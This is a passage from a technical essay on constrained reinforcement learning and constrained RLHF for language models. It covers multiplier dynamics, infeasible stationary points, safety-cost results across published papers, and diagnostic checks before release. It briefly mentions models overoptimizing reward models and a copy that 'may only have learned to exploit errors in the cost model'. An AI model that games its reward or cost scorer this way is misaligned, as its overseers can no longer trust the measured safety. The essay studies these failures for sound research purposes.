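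A multiplier that was too small or rose too slowly could explain the Swimmer result. All ten runs would then end at a similar cost, which fits the small spread of 3.93. But the spread would also be small if all ten runs had entered the same trap. The multiplier's value during training would help distinguish between these two explanations. Yang and colleagues plot it for CUP, but a plot for PPO-Lagrangian would be more useful.

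*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tried to force zero violations by setting the cost limit below zero, a limit no policy can meet because costs are never negative. With a limit of zero, both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had still incurred a small cost on Safety Gym. A limit of −0.1 brought CPO close to zero violations and a limit of −1 eliminated them, but CPO's reward fell sharply. Negative limits made no difference for PPO-Lagrangian.

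With a limit of −1, CPO trains almost entirely on cost. It reached zero cost this way, so no trap prevented it from getting from its starting policy to a safe one. The experiment did not start from the policies that CPO had reached with a limit of zero, so it doesn't show whether CPO could have reached a safe policy from those.

He and colleagues explain the PPO-Lagrangian result by saying that a negative limit applies roughly the same penalty at each update. The optimizer may also contribute. In the SafePO settings that Wagner and colleagues list, the Adam optimizer updates the multiplier. Adam's steps are nearly the same size whether the violation is large or small, as long as its sign stays the same. If He and colleagues' code also used Adam this way, a limit of −1 would have raised the multiplier barely faster than a limit of 0.

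Other results make a weak penalty an unlikely cause of the violations. With a limit of zero, TRPO-Lagrangian ended on Point Goal with a reward of 0.11 and a cost of 17. The penalty was apparently strong enough to suppress almost all progress toward the goal, but the robot still entered hazards. CPO's reward there was −1.5, so pursuing reward does not explain its remaining violations either.

Sun and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient of their method, FCPO, from 5 to 40. On CarGoal, its cost stayed between 29.3 and 29.9, above the limit of 25. Lower costs were possible, since P3O, another penalty method, averaged 15.7 on that task, though with almost no reward. A trap would explain why the coefficient had little effect, but Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to FCPO's multipliers, which adapt during training.

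### Errors in the measured cost

The cost at a trap depends on the shape of the cost function, so it need not be near the limit. A final cost just above the limit therefore suggests a different cause, such as a cost critic that consistently underestimates cost. FCPO's results on CarGoal and Sun and colleagues' results on PointGoal both fit this explanation. On PointGoal, all five algorithms violated the limit, but their average costs were between 26.5 and 29.8.

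Those five violations may be noise. Sun and colleagues trained each policy with one seed and tested it with ten. CPO's cost on PointGoal was 26.45 ± 26.08, which is 1.45 above the limit of 25. If each test seed counts as one observation, the standard error is about 8. The other four algorithms were also within one standard error of the limit.

Larger violations are also hard to interpret from a single training seed. On SafetyHumanoid, P3O had an average cost of 286, while CPO's was 0.16. The limit was clearly attainable, but one run can't show whether P3O usually fails there or had an unlucky start.

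Sun and colleagues trained a policy that chose its actions at random from a distribution, but in the test it always took the most likely action. On PointCircle this change roughly doubled FCPO's reward, from about 47 to 96. Removing the randomness can also change the cost, so a policy may satisfy its limit in training and break it in the test, or the reverse.

When violations are rare, the cost gradient is also hard to estimate. Wagner and colleagues collected 20,000 steps for each update, which is 20 episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps. CPO's safety probability on Point Goal was 0.86, so only about three of those episodes would contain a violation. They believe such sparse costs and noisy gradients partly explain why every method fell short on the harder tasks.

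An experiment by He and colleagues supports this view. They replaced the usual cost with one that penalizes every step that brings the robot closer to the nearest obstacle. PPO-Lagrangian then reached almost zero violations with a satisfactory reward. CPO reached zero quickly, but its reward got worse.

The original cost was therefore part of the problem, though the experiment does not show why. Its true gradient may have been useful but the estimates too noisy, in which case more episodes per update would also have helped. Or the true gradient may have been close to zero, as it is at an infeasible stationary point, and the new cost provided a larger one.

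### What evidence would identify a trap?

Three findings would together make a strong case that a particular run had ended in a trap:

- The cost gradient is close to zero at the final policy, based on enough episodes to distinguish a small gradient from noise.
- Further training on the cost alone does not bring the policy within the limit.
- Another run on the same task, with the same kind of policy, does meet the limit.

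A policy with a small gradient may just be learning slowly, and if it still violates the limit after further training, the limit may be impossible to meet. A successful run elsewhere shows only that the limit can be met.

The main results of these six papers include many successful runs, but they don't include the size of the final cost gradient or the effect of continuing to train a violating policy on cost alone. Wagner and colleagues came closest to measuring the gradient. For Car Circle and Point Button, they plotted the angle between each policy update and the direction that would lower the cost. These angles show whether an update follows the cost gradient, but not how large that gradient is. On Car Circle, CPO was also already safe in 99% of episodes.

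A failed run is best compared with a successful run that differs only in its seed. Ma and colleagues' Lagrangian runs may have succeeded on some seeds and failed on others, but Wagner and colleagues' results include a clearer case. On the Hopper velocity task, TRPO-Lagrangian had a safety probability of 0.60 ± 0.50 over five seeds. Because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, a spread this large means that some runs were almost always safe and others almost never were. Three safe runs and two unsafe ones would fit these figures.

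If the runs did split that way, the two unsafe ones had an average cost of about 5 per episode. Training them further on the cost alone would directly test whether they were trapped. If their cost fell to zero, the likely cause of the violation would be a weak multiplier or too little training. If it stayed near 5 and a precise estimate of the gradient was close to zero, a trap would be the best explanation.

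## Could this happen when a large language model is trained under constraints?

Nothing known rules this out, but nobody appears to have shown that a published large-model run ended at an infeasible stationary point. Some runs have finished above their limits, and in the clearest cases a longer run or another method then satisfied the same limit. The most likely cause of getting stuck at such a point is a prompt that the model almost never answers acceptably, because training then has almost no acceptable answers to reinforce.

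### How limits enter language-model training

Developers commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token (a word or part of a word) is the action.

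Limits can enter this process in several forms:

- A cost model, trained on people's judgments of harm, scores each answer, and the average score must stay below a limit.
- Several reward models each measure one quality, and each average must stay above a floor.
- A program or another model checks each answer against a rule, for example on format or length, and the share of violations must stay small.
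- The trained model must stay close to a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

With a reward model R and a cost model C that score answer y to prompt x, a common version of the problem is

maximize E[R(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d.

The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference model π_ref, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. Some programs raise β when the divergence exceeds a threshold and lower it otherwise. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that β then acts as a Lagrange multiplier, so even ordinary RLHF can be a form of constrained optimization.

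### The first constrained methods

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, to be helpful while keeping its average cost under a limit. Crowdworkers checked each answer for 14 kinds of harm and ranked pairs of answers separately for harm and helpfulness. The cost model learned to give harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. The multiplier follows the rule

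ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_c − d),

where J_c is a moving average of the cost and α is a step size. Under a constant violation, this multiplier grows much faster than the usual additive one. With the settings of the last training round (α = 0.04 and λ = 1 at the start), a constant violation of 1 would double λ in 13 updates and take it past 100 in 27, unless a cap stopped it. The additive rule would only reach about 2.1.

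Safe RLHF also divides the combined reward and cost loss by 1 + λ, the rescaling discussed earlier. As λ grows at an infeasible stationary point, the policy's updates would therefore come mostly from the terms that keep it close to the reference model and train it on a set of supervised examples.

The published runs did not end with a policy that violated its constraints. Crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of the original model's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training. The limit on the average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Dai and colleagues plotted the multiplier for the first round only.

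Moskovitz and colleagues instead used constraints to keep training from pushing reward scores too high. A reward model only approximates what people want, so raising its score eventually makes answers worse. They trained GPT-2 on everyday dialogue with two scores, one for wording and one for intent, and found the levels beyond which further increases lowered an independent quality measure. They then used these levels as minimums, maximums or exact targets for the scores. In one version, the objective was to stay close to the original model, and the two scores were constraints. They report that the scores stayed in their useful range and that quality improved.

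They also acknowledge that the problem is nonconvex in the policy. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, similarly maximizes one quality of a language model while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds.

### Safe averages with unsafe answers

A limit on the average cost lets very safe answers offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this safety compensation. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is unsafe. Dai and colleagues first required every answer to be safe, but replaced this with a limit on the average because the stricter requirement is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

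Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, subtracts λ·max{C(x, y), 0} from the reward, so safe answers cannot offset unsafe ones. The weight λ can rise to a cap but never falls. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for reward first and then for safety (*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, 2024). The table shows the average cost, which has a limit of 0, and the share of answers that the cost model rates as safe.

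| Method | Alpaca-7B: cost | Alpaca-7B: safe | Llama3.2-3B: cost | Llama3.2-3B: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 7.51 | 41.59% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | −6.92 | 76.74% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 4.12 | 53.73% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | −12.43 | 91.46% |

On Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF easily met the average limit, yet nearly a quarter of its answers were unsafe. RePO did better but did not make every answer safe, which is its goal. These scores also come from the same cost model that guided the training. When GPT-4 judged answers to a mostly different set of prompts, it rated only 72% and 69% of RePO's answers as safe.

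SACPO's result on Llama3.2-3B is the only clear violation of the average limit. A weak penalty is the most likely cause, because SACPO balances safety against helpfulness with a weight chosen in advance. Its helpfulness score rose by 2.90, and both other methods met the limit from the same starting model.

Safety compensation could also hide a trap. If 5% of prompts have a cost of 10 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is −0.45. A Lagrangian method would then lower its multiplier, even if the model could not improve on the unsafe 5%.

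Later methods change the constraint or how they enforce it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one method that requires a high-confidence safety guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer, without changing the model's weights. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the Safe RLHF multiplier rule to models that also process images, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty.

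### Multipliers that rise without a trap

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards instead of training a critic. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

This division can cancel the multiplier. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a two-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, with limits of 10% on harmful help and 10% on refusals of harmless requests. If p is the estimated probability that an answer is harmful, its reward on a harmful prompt is 1 − (1 + λ)p, and its advantage is

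A = −(1 + λ)(p − mean p) / ((1 + λ)·std p) = −(p − mean p) / std p.

The multiplier has no effect on the result. In Han's runs with this formula, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 while the estimated harm rate during training stayed between 15% and 21%. The cost gradient was usable in these runs, but the normalization discarded its weight. A trap would produce the same pattern of persistent violation and a rising multiplier.

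A biased scorer can produce the same curve when the model isn't violating the constraint. One of Han's scorers overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so even a model that never refused would appear to violate the 10% limit. The multiplier for refusals rose to between 1.5 and 3.0, although an independent judge put the true refusal rate at about 2%. The high multiplier discouraged the model from refusing harmful requests too.

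Han corrected the scores with a few hundred labeled answers and standardized the reward and each cost separately before combining them. Averaged over three seeds, harmful answers on new prompts fell to 4.8%, compared with 8.9% for GRPO without limits. The multiplier for harm settled, and the one for refusals stayed near zero. In an experiment with a different scorer and a 5% limit on harm, the estimated rate was still 9% after 80 steps and λ was still rising. A run of 120 steps settled, so the 80-step run had ended too early.

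Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, had introduced this separate standardization. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path, with a target of 99% compliance for each of three rules: avoid collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction. When they combined the scores before standardizing, compliance with the drivable-area rule stayed below its target even when that rule had nearly all the weight. With separate standardization, compliance with that rule improved within about 1,000 steps.

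The final model still missed all three targets on the test scenes, scoring 95.7%, 92.8% and 98.9%. These scenes were harder than the training scenes, so poor generalization may explain the shortfall. A rule-based planner with privileged information avoided collisions in only 94.4% of the test scenes.

Girgis and colleagues also trained models to solve school math problems briefly, with correctness and format as constraints. When they combined the scores before standardizing them, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 120 tokens per answer and got 73% right. Standardizing each score separately raised those figures to 257 tokens and 89%, so the wrong normalization had made the model's answers shorter at the expense of correctness.

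| Work | Limit | Final result | Multiplier curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Average cost of 0, later −3 | Met, by Peng and colleagues' measurement | First round only |
| Peng and colleagues (RePO) | Every answer safe | Missed, with 4% to 9% unsafe | Main text plots costs instead |
| Girgis and colleagues (driving) | 99% compliance with three rules | Missed on the test scenes | Yes |
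| Han (corrected scores) | 10% harmful answers | Met, with 4.8% | Yes |

None of these results includes a measured cost gradient at a final model that violates its constraints, so none of them establishes a trap. The models are also small by current standards, with eight billion parameters or fewer.

### Why a trap is plausible

The best-documented reason for concern is that a prompt gives no gradient when all its likely answers score the same. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that

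‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6Lγ·σ(x)^(2/3),

where V(x) is the expected score on prompt x, σ(x) is the standard deviation of the score over the model's answers, L is the answer length in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the parameters affect the model's outputs. The theorem holds for any bounded score, including a cost. If every likely answer breaks a rule equally badly, σ is close to zero and so is the gradient.

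Razin and colleagues tested GPT-2 and another small model, T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets. Three contained many prompts for which the reward was low on average and barely varied, and reinforcement learning barely improved the answers to them. Higher learning rates, more random sampling, a bonus for varied answers and the Adam optimizer did not solve the problem. Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so these prompts still contribute a negligible share of it. The theorem suggests that the problem is worst when training is meant to reverse an existing behavior, which is often the purpose of a safety constraint.

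Suppose a model complies with a rule on a prompt with probability p, and GRPO samples eight answers. If all eight break the rule to the same degree, every advantage is zero. The last column gives the true slope of the compliance rate when a single logit controls p.

| p | Chance of a compliant answer among 8 | Slope p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 0.090 |
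| 0.5 | 99.6% | 0.250 |

At p = 0.001, about one group in 125 contains a compliant answer. Standardization then gives that answer an advantage of about 2.6, so the update is strong but rare. The policy isn't at a stationary point, because the true slope is small but positive. A batch of 512 such prompts would contain about four useful groups, and training could slowly succeed. If only one prompt in the training set is like this, the run will probably end before training succeeds.

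A true trap also requires a gradient that is zero or points the wrong way. Poor coverage could cause this, as in the file-format example. Suppose a model must wrap part of its answer in an opening and a closing marker, and an opening marker alone is worse than neither. Until the model closes the marker often enough, training on the cost makes the opening marker rarer, which leaves fewer chances to learn to close it. Two of the three conditions that exclude traps largely hold for a language model, because it receives all the text so far as input and its environment only appends each token. The third condition, good coverage, can fail because training starts from prompts, not from the middle of unusual answers.

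Shared parameters could also trap training at a policy that violates its limits. Suppose a model helps with 20% of harmful requests and refuses 20% of harmless ones, with a limit of 10% on each. If every available change raised or lowered refusals equally on both kinds of request, reducing one violation would worsen the other, as with the car's collision and red-light limits. A model that could tell the requests apart might still meet both limits. Runs from the same pretrained model would also tend to have the same problem, as with the shared starting points discussed earlier.

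Developers sometimes remove the prompts on which a trap is most likely. Han started with 598 harmful prompts and kept only the 130 for which four sampled answers included both harmful and harmless ones, because the others would give no useful comparison. This filter is a sensible way to save computing time, but it excludes any prompt that the model always answers harmfully. Success on the remaining prompts is therefore weak evidence that training can correct consistently harmful answers.

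### Why traps may be uncommon

A large model has billions of parameters, and the violation is at a local minimum only if no small change to them lowers it. In the example with two kinds of request, a single direction that separates them is enough to escape. Han's final model met both limits. But size helps less when all the sampled answers score the same, because Razin and colleagues' bound applies to the whole gradient, however many parameters the model has.

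The constrained problem itself is also easier than the training process suggests. If a model could set the probability of every answer separately, the best policy for a given multiplier would be

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β).

For a prompt with p = 0.001, equal rewards for all answers, a cost of 1 for breaking the rule, and β = 0.1, a multiplier of about 0.69 would raise compliance to 50%, and 0.91 would raise it to 90%. A modest multiplier is enough in principle, but gradient methods rarely sample the answers they need to reinforce.

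Developers can supply those answers. SACPO can train on pairs in which people have already marked the safer answer, so the model does not have to produce one itself. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) uses the same kind of data with a limit on the expected cost and a multiplier. Supervised training before reinforcement learning also helps. For some of Razin and colleagues' datasets, supervised examples for 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved with examples for all of them. If supervised training raised p from 0.001 to 0.1, the share of useful groups in the table above would increase from 0.8% to 57%.

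Instructions can have a similar effect without training. When Han told the original model to decline harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell from 17.1% to 5.0%. The model could evidently already produce compliant answers, which a developer could use as supervised examples.

Many safety limits also have an obvious feasible policy, which is to refuse. Pretrained chat models can already refuse, and a short refusal complies with most limits on harmful content. A second limit, on refusing harmless requests, can rule this policy out. Han's instruction also made the model refuse 25% of the harmless but risky-looking requests in the main test, well above the 10% limit, although the rate was 7.3% on a larger set. Refusing doesn't help when the constraint is a floor on correct answers, as in Girgis and colleagues' math experiments, because the model has to give correct answers, which it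 may rarely produce.

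## How could a team detect the failure before release?

Testing a finished model on fresh data shows whether it violates its constraints. Finding out why may take up to four more checks. The cause matters because a larger multiplier fixes a weak penalty but not a trap. The table lists the checks roughly in order of the effort they require.

| Check | What it takes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
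| Measure every constraint on fresh data | Sampling and scoring answers | Published practice for language models |
| Read the training record | Logs and saved checkpoints | Published practice, though some papers omit the multiplier |
| Estimate two residuals | Gradients from several large batches | Nonlinear programming |
| Train on cost alone | A short extra run | Nonlinear programming, where it resembles a restoration phase |
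| Start from another model | A full extra run | Nonlinear programming, where solver manuals advise it |

### Measuring every constraint on fresh data

Suppose a language model is allowed to break a rule in at most 1% of its answers. The team samples 10,000 answers to prompts it did not use for training or for choosing between runs, and finds 160 violations. The estimated rate is 1.6%, with a standard error of √(0.016 × 0.984/10,000), or about 0.13 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 1.35% to 1.85%, so the model breaks the limit. With 120 violations, the interval would be 0.99% to 1.41%, and the team could not be sure whether the model breaks the limit.

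For a release decision, the model should have to prove that it complies. The team then needs an upper confidence bound below the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use the bound from Student's t-test:

upper bound = mean + t·s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the m measured costs and t depends on the confidence level. At 95% confidence and a limit of 1%, a model passes with at most 84 violations in 10,000 answers. A model with a true rate of 0.8% would still fail about three times in ten, so it helps to train toward a stricter limit than the one that applies at release.

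The t-test assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when violations are very rare. Hoeffding's inequality requires only that costs lie in a known range, but it is much stricter. For 10,000 yes-or-no results, it adds 1.2 percentage points to the measured rate, so even a model with no violations would fail. An exact binomial test suits yes-or-no results better, and a model would pass it after 299 answers without a violation.

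Each constraint needs its own test. If each test passes a violating model at most 5% of the time, and a model must pass every test, then a model that breaks any limit has at most a 5% chance of release, however many limits there are. But adding tests also makes compliant models fail more often. With ten independent tests that each wrongly fail a compliant model 5% of the time, a compliant model has about a 40% chance of failing at least one.

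The team can sample another 100 answers to each prompt that produced a violation. If all 100 break the rule, the model probably complies on that prompt less than about 3% of the time, and reinforcement learning had few compliant answers to reinforce. If half of them comply, a lack of compliant answers is not the problem.

### Reading the training record

The classic warning sign is a multiplier λ that keeps rising while the cost stays flat. With the example's excess of 0.006 and a step size of 0.1, the plain update adds only 0.0006 to λ each time, or 6 over 10,000 updates. On a plot with a wide scale, λ could appear to have settled.

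The team can also use the rate of this rise to calculate the violation that the training program measured. If λ rose by only 0.0001 per update, the program measured an excess of 0.001. The fresh data show six times as much, which suggests that the program misestimated the cost. This calculation does not work if an optimizer such as Adam rescales the multiplier's steps.

The reward helps to interpret a rising multiplier. If λ doubles and the reward falls, the penalty is still changing the policy and may only need more time. If λ doubles and neither the reward nor the cost moves, the multiplier may be scaling a gradient of zero, as in a trap, or the program may be canceling the multiplier, as GRPO's normalization did in Han's runs.

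The team should also check whether the multiplier has a cap, and the code is a more reliable source for this than the paper. In *CSPO*, for example, the convergence analysis keeps λ between 0 and a maximum λ_max, but the algorithm's update only stops λ from falling below zero.

*CSPO* introduces measures that are useful here, including time-to-safety, which is how long a run takes to return to its limit, and violation frequency, which is how often it breaks the limit during training. A run that oscillates crosses the limit repeatedly, while a run that enters a trap early may never meet it. If an earlier checkpoint did meet the limit, testing it on fresh data could show, with little extra work, that the limit is attainable.

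Optimization solvers log more useful information than most training programs do. According to COIN-OR, IPOPT prints the objective, the constraint violation, the error in the optimality conditions and the step length at every iteration. Logging the step length would be especially useful for neural networks, because many training runs reduce the learning rate toward zero near the end. This makes every training curve flatten, whether or not the policy has reached a stationary point.

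### The two residuals

The next check is to measure how close the final model is to each kind of stationary point. Burke and colleagues use two residuals, numbers that are zero when a set of conditions holds exactly. For inequality constraints, the residual for infeasible stationarity is the largest of these quantities:

- ‖λ₁∇c₁ + … + λₘ∇cₘ‖
- (1 − λ_i)·max{c_i, 0} for each constraint
- λ_i·max{−c_i, 0} for each constraint

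The weights λ_i are the ones in the definition of an infeasible stationary point, and the last two quantities show whether they have the values the definition requires. If this residual, R_inf, is zero and the violation is positive, the point is an infeasible stationary point.

The residual for optimality, R_opt, uses its own multipliers μ_i ≥ 0. It is the larger of

- ‖ρ∇f + μ₁∇c₁ + … + μₘ∇cₘ‖
- the largest value of |μ_i c_i|.

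If ρ is positive and both R_opt and the violation are zero, the point satisfies the KKT conditions. Burke and colleagues keep the two sets of multipliers separate because their algorithm must implicitly determine whether it is solving the original problem or minimizing the violation.

In the two-action example, the cost peaks at p = 0.375. R_inf is zero there, but with ρ = 1 the slope of the reward keeps R_opt at 1 or more. At the best feasible policy, p ≈ 0.890, a multiplier of about 0.606 makes R_opt zero.

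A team that checks only the gradient of the training loss could mistake a weak penalty for a trap. Suppose the reward is −½(x − 1)², the cost is x and the limit is 0.2. With a fixed penalty of 0.3, training settles at x = 0.7, where the gradients of the reward and the penalty cancel, so the gradient of the loss is zero, as it would be in a trap. But the cost still has a slope of 1, and a penalty of 0.8 would bring x down to 0.2.

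### Estimating a small gradient from noisy data

For a single broken limit, the main part of R_inf is the size of the cost gradient. A team can only estimate this gradient from sampled answers, and the obvious estimate of its size is too large. If a batch gives the gradient g + e, where g is the true gradient and e is noise with mean zero, then

E‖g + e‖² = ‖g‖² + E‖e‖².

The noise does not average out, because squaring makes it positive. The remedy is to take two independent batches and multiply their gradients together:

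E[(g + e₁)·(g + e₂)] = ‖g‖².

The three terms that contain noise average to zero because e₁ and e₂ are independent, so the inner product is an unbiased estimate of the squared gradient norm.

Suppose the true gradient has norm 0.01, so its squared norm is 0.0001, and the noise in a single answer's gradient has a total variance of 100. When the gradient is averaged over a batch of 10,000 answers, the noise adds 0.01 to the squared norm on average. A team that used this one batch to estimate the gradient's norm would get about 0.1, ten times the true value, and could miss a real trap. The inner product of the average gradients from two independent batches of this size averages 0.0001, which is the true squared norm.

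An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use. If the noise is spread evenly over a million directions in parameter space, the inner product has a standard deviation of about 0.00001, a tenth of the quantity being measured. If the noise is concentrated in 100 directions, the standard deviation is about 0.001, ten times that quantity. Individual estimates can then be negative, even though the squared norm they estimate cannot be. Ten batches form 45 pairs, and averaging over them cuts this part of the noise by a factor of nearly seven. The team can also use the variation between pairs to roughly estimate the remaining error.

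The batches must not share prompts, or their shared noise will inflate the estimate again. The team must also measure the gradient of the cost alone. Clipping, GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the KL penalty and Adam's rescaling all change that gradient, so the team should turn them off for this measurement.

If the policy breaks several limits, their gradients may cancel even though none of them is small. To detect this, the team needs the inner product of every pair of constraint gradients, again taken across independent batches. For the car that breaks its collision and red-light limits, suppose both gradients have size 1 and their inner product is −1. The squared size of their sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the gradients cancel and the team has found the trap.

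### How small is small?

The size of a gradient depends on the units of the parameters. If a programmer stores θ/10 instead of θ, every gradient becomes ten times as large, although the policy and its cost stay the same. So no fixed threshold on gradient size can separate a trap from an ordinary point.

The violation divided by the gradient norm, which *CSPO* uses to scale its correction, is easier to judge because it is a distance. It is how far the parameters would have to move to reach the limit if the slope stayed the same, and the team can compare it with how far they moved during the whole run. For example, the two-action policy with a logit started at p = 0.5 and ended at p = 0.01, so the logit moved 4.6 during training. The violation is 0.212 and the gradient is about 0.0116, so the distance to the limit is about 18. The policy would have to move about four times as far as it did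 in training, even if the slope flattened no further.

Rescaling all parameters by the same factor scales both distances equally, so the comparison doesn't change. It can still be misleading if some parameters affect the policy far more than others. CPO's predicted reduction in cost within a trust region avoids this problem because the trust region measures distance by the change in action probabilities.

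A small gradient also does not distinguish a local minimum of the violation from a peak or a saddle point. To tell them apart, the team has to move the policy away from that point, which the next check does.

### Training on cost alone

A team can copy the final model and train the copy only to reduce the total constraint violation. That total should include a KL limit if the limit is a real requirement, but the team should leave out a KL term that only stabilizes training, because it could keep the policy from changing.

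A team can use the gradient estimate to judge how long to wait for the cost to fall to its limit. A small gradient step of size η lowers the cost by about η‖∇J_c‖². If the cost exceeds the limit by 0.006, the squared gradient norm is 0.0001 and η is 0.1, the policy would need about 600 updates to reach the limit at this rate. With a squared norm of 0.000001, it would need 60,000.

A team can learn more by training a second copy with the original objective, the same multiplier and a restored learning rate. If the cost falls in this copy too, the original run stopped too early or its steps became too small. If the cost falls only in the copy trained on cost, the reward was keeping the policy's cost above the limit, and a larger multiplier should help.

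The copy trained on cost alone may become useless for its task, for example by refusing every request. It is still useful for the diagnosis as long as the team tests it on fresh data with a scorer that wasn't used in training. Otherwise the copy may only have learned to exploit errors in the cost model.

If the cost stays above the limit, the policy is probably in a local minimum of the violation, or else no policy can comply.

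### Starting from another model

To show that training got stuck, and not that the limits are impossible to meet together, the team needs one policy that meets every requirement, including any minimum for correct answers. That policy might be an earlier checkpoint, an older release or a version that a developer has fine-tuned on compliant answers.

The team then repeats the constrained training from that model. If the new run stays within the limit and earns a similar reward, the starting point was the main problem. The team could also release the new model if it passes the same test on fresh data. Changing only the random seed is a weaker test, since runs from one pretrained model tend to converge to similar policies.

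When both models have the same architecture, the team can first try a test that needs less compute. The team moves the parameters in a straight line from the violating model to the compliant one and measures the cost at, say, ten points along the way. If the cost falls from the first small step onward, the violating model is not at a local minimum. If the cost rises and then falls, as it does between p = 0 and p = 1 in the two-action example, this barrier is evidence of a trap, but a large network may have a way around it.

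### Matching the results to a cause

| Cause | Training record | Gradient of the violation | Training on cost alone | Another start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | Multiplier rises or sits at its cap while the cost is flat | Near zero | Cost stays above the limit | At least one complies |
| False convergence | Steps shrink toward zero | Clearly above zero | Cost falls once the steps are larger | Usually unnecessary |
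| Oscillation | Multiplier and cost rise and fall in turn | Usually above zero | Cost falls | Usually unnecessary |
| Weak multiplier | Multiplier is low, capped or still rising | Above zero, but the reward pulls the other way | Cost falls | Usually unnecessary |
| Misestimated cost | Cost in training is below the cost on fresh data | Depends on which cost the team uses | Cost on fresh data falls only with better estimates | Likely to have the same problem |
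| Impossible limit | Same as for a trap | Near zero once the cost has settled | Cost stays above the limit | None complies |

Three diagnoses remain uncertain even after all five checks. If the team finds no compliant model, the limit may be impossible to meet, or every training run may have gotten stuck at a policy that violates it. More failed restarts cannot prove which explanation is right.

A very flat slope is also hard to tell from a slope of zero. The policy could be moving toward compliance so slowly that neither the gradient estimate nor an extra run within the team's compute budget can detect it. The difference matters mainly for choosing a remedy and hardly affects the release decision, since the model violates its limit either way.

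One cause can also lead to another. For example, if the multiplier starts too low, the reward can push the two-action policy into its trap. The checks at the end of the run would identify the trap, but the team would have to look at the early part of the record to learn that a higher initial multiplier could have prevented it.

### Algorithms that can refuse to return a policy

Instead of relying on a team to run these tests, an algorithm can make the first one a condition for returning anything. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behavior, which is positive when the behavior is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability δ. The algorithm a, trained on random data D, must satisfy

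Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The algorithm splits the data in two, uses one part to choose a candidate, and uses the other to compute an upper confidence bound on g for that candidate. If the bound is at most zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found". The guarantee does not depend on how the algorithm searches for the candidate, so it holds even if the search ends in a trap.

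Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm on insulin dosing, using a detailed simulator of a person with type 1 diabetes. They defined the undesirable outcome as an increase in low blood sugar compared with the current treatment. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that caused this increase, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a treatment in 200 trials. It kept the current treatment until it had enough evidence for a better one, which took between one and five months of simulated data.

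Chittepu and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in a method called HC-RLHF. It trains a candidate much as Safe RLHF does, but under a stricter constraint:

mean cost + K × standard deviation ≤ limit.

The margin K is larger for small training batches or a small test set. With batches of 64 answers, 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the paper's formula gives a K of about 0.69, almost all of it due to the batch size. The team then runs the t-test on the candidate using held-out prompts.

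HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model in 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1. With 95% confidence, its failure rate is at most 9.5%, so the trials only just support the guaranteed limit of 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that the stricter constraint works, but not whether the algorithm rejects unsafe candidates.

A second experiment compared the two methods on a three-billion-parameter model with cost limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with one run for each limit. HC-RLHF met all five. Safe RLHF broke the limits of −9 and −12, which were evidently attainable from the same base model. This could be a trap, but a simpler explanation is that a Lagrangian method that works perfectly ends right at its limit, so the slightest error can put it above. Chittepu and colleagues report only whether each model was safe, so we can't use the size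 of the violations to judge which explanation is right.

When an algorithm returns "No solution found", the result doesn't show whether the candidate is in a trap, no policy can meet the limit, or there are too few test data. More test data would help only in the last case. If the candidate's true cost is above the limit, more data make a refusal more certain.

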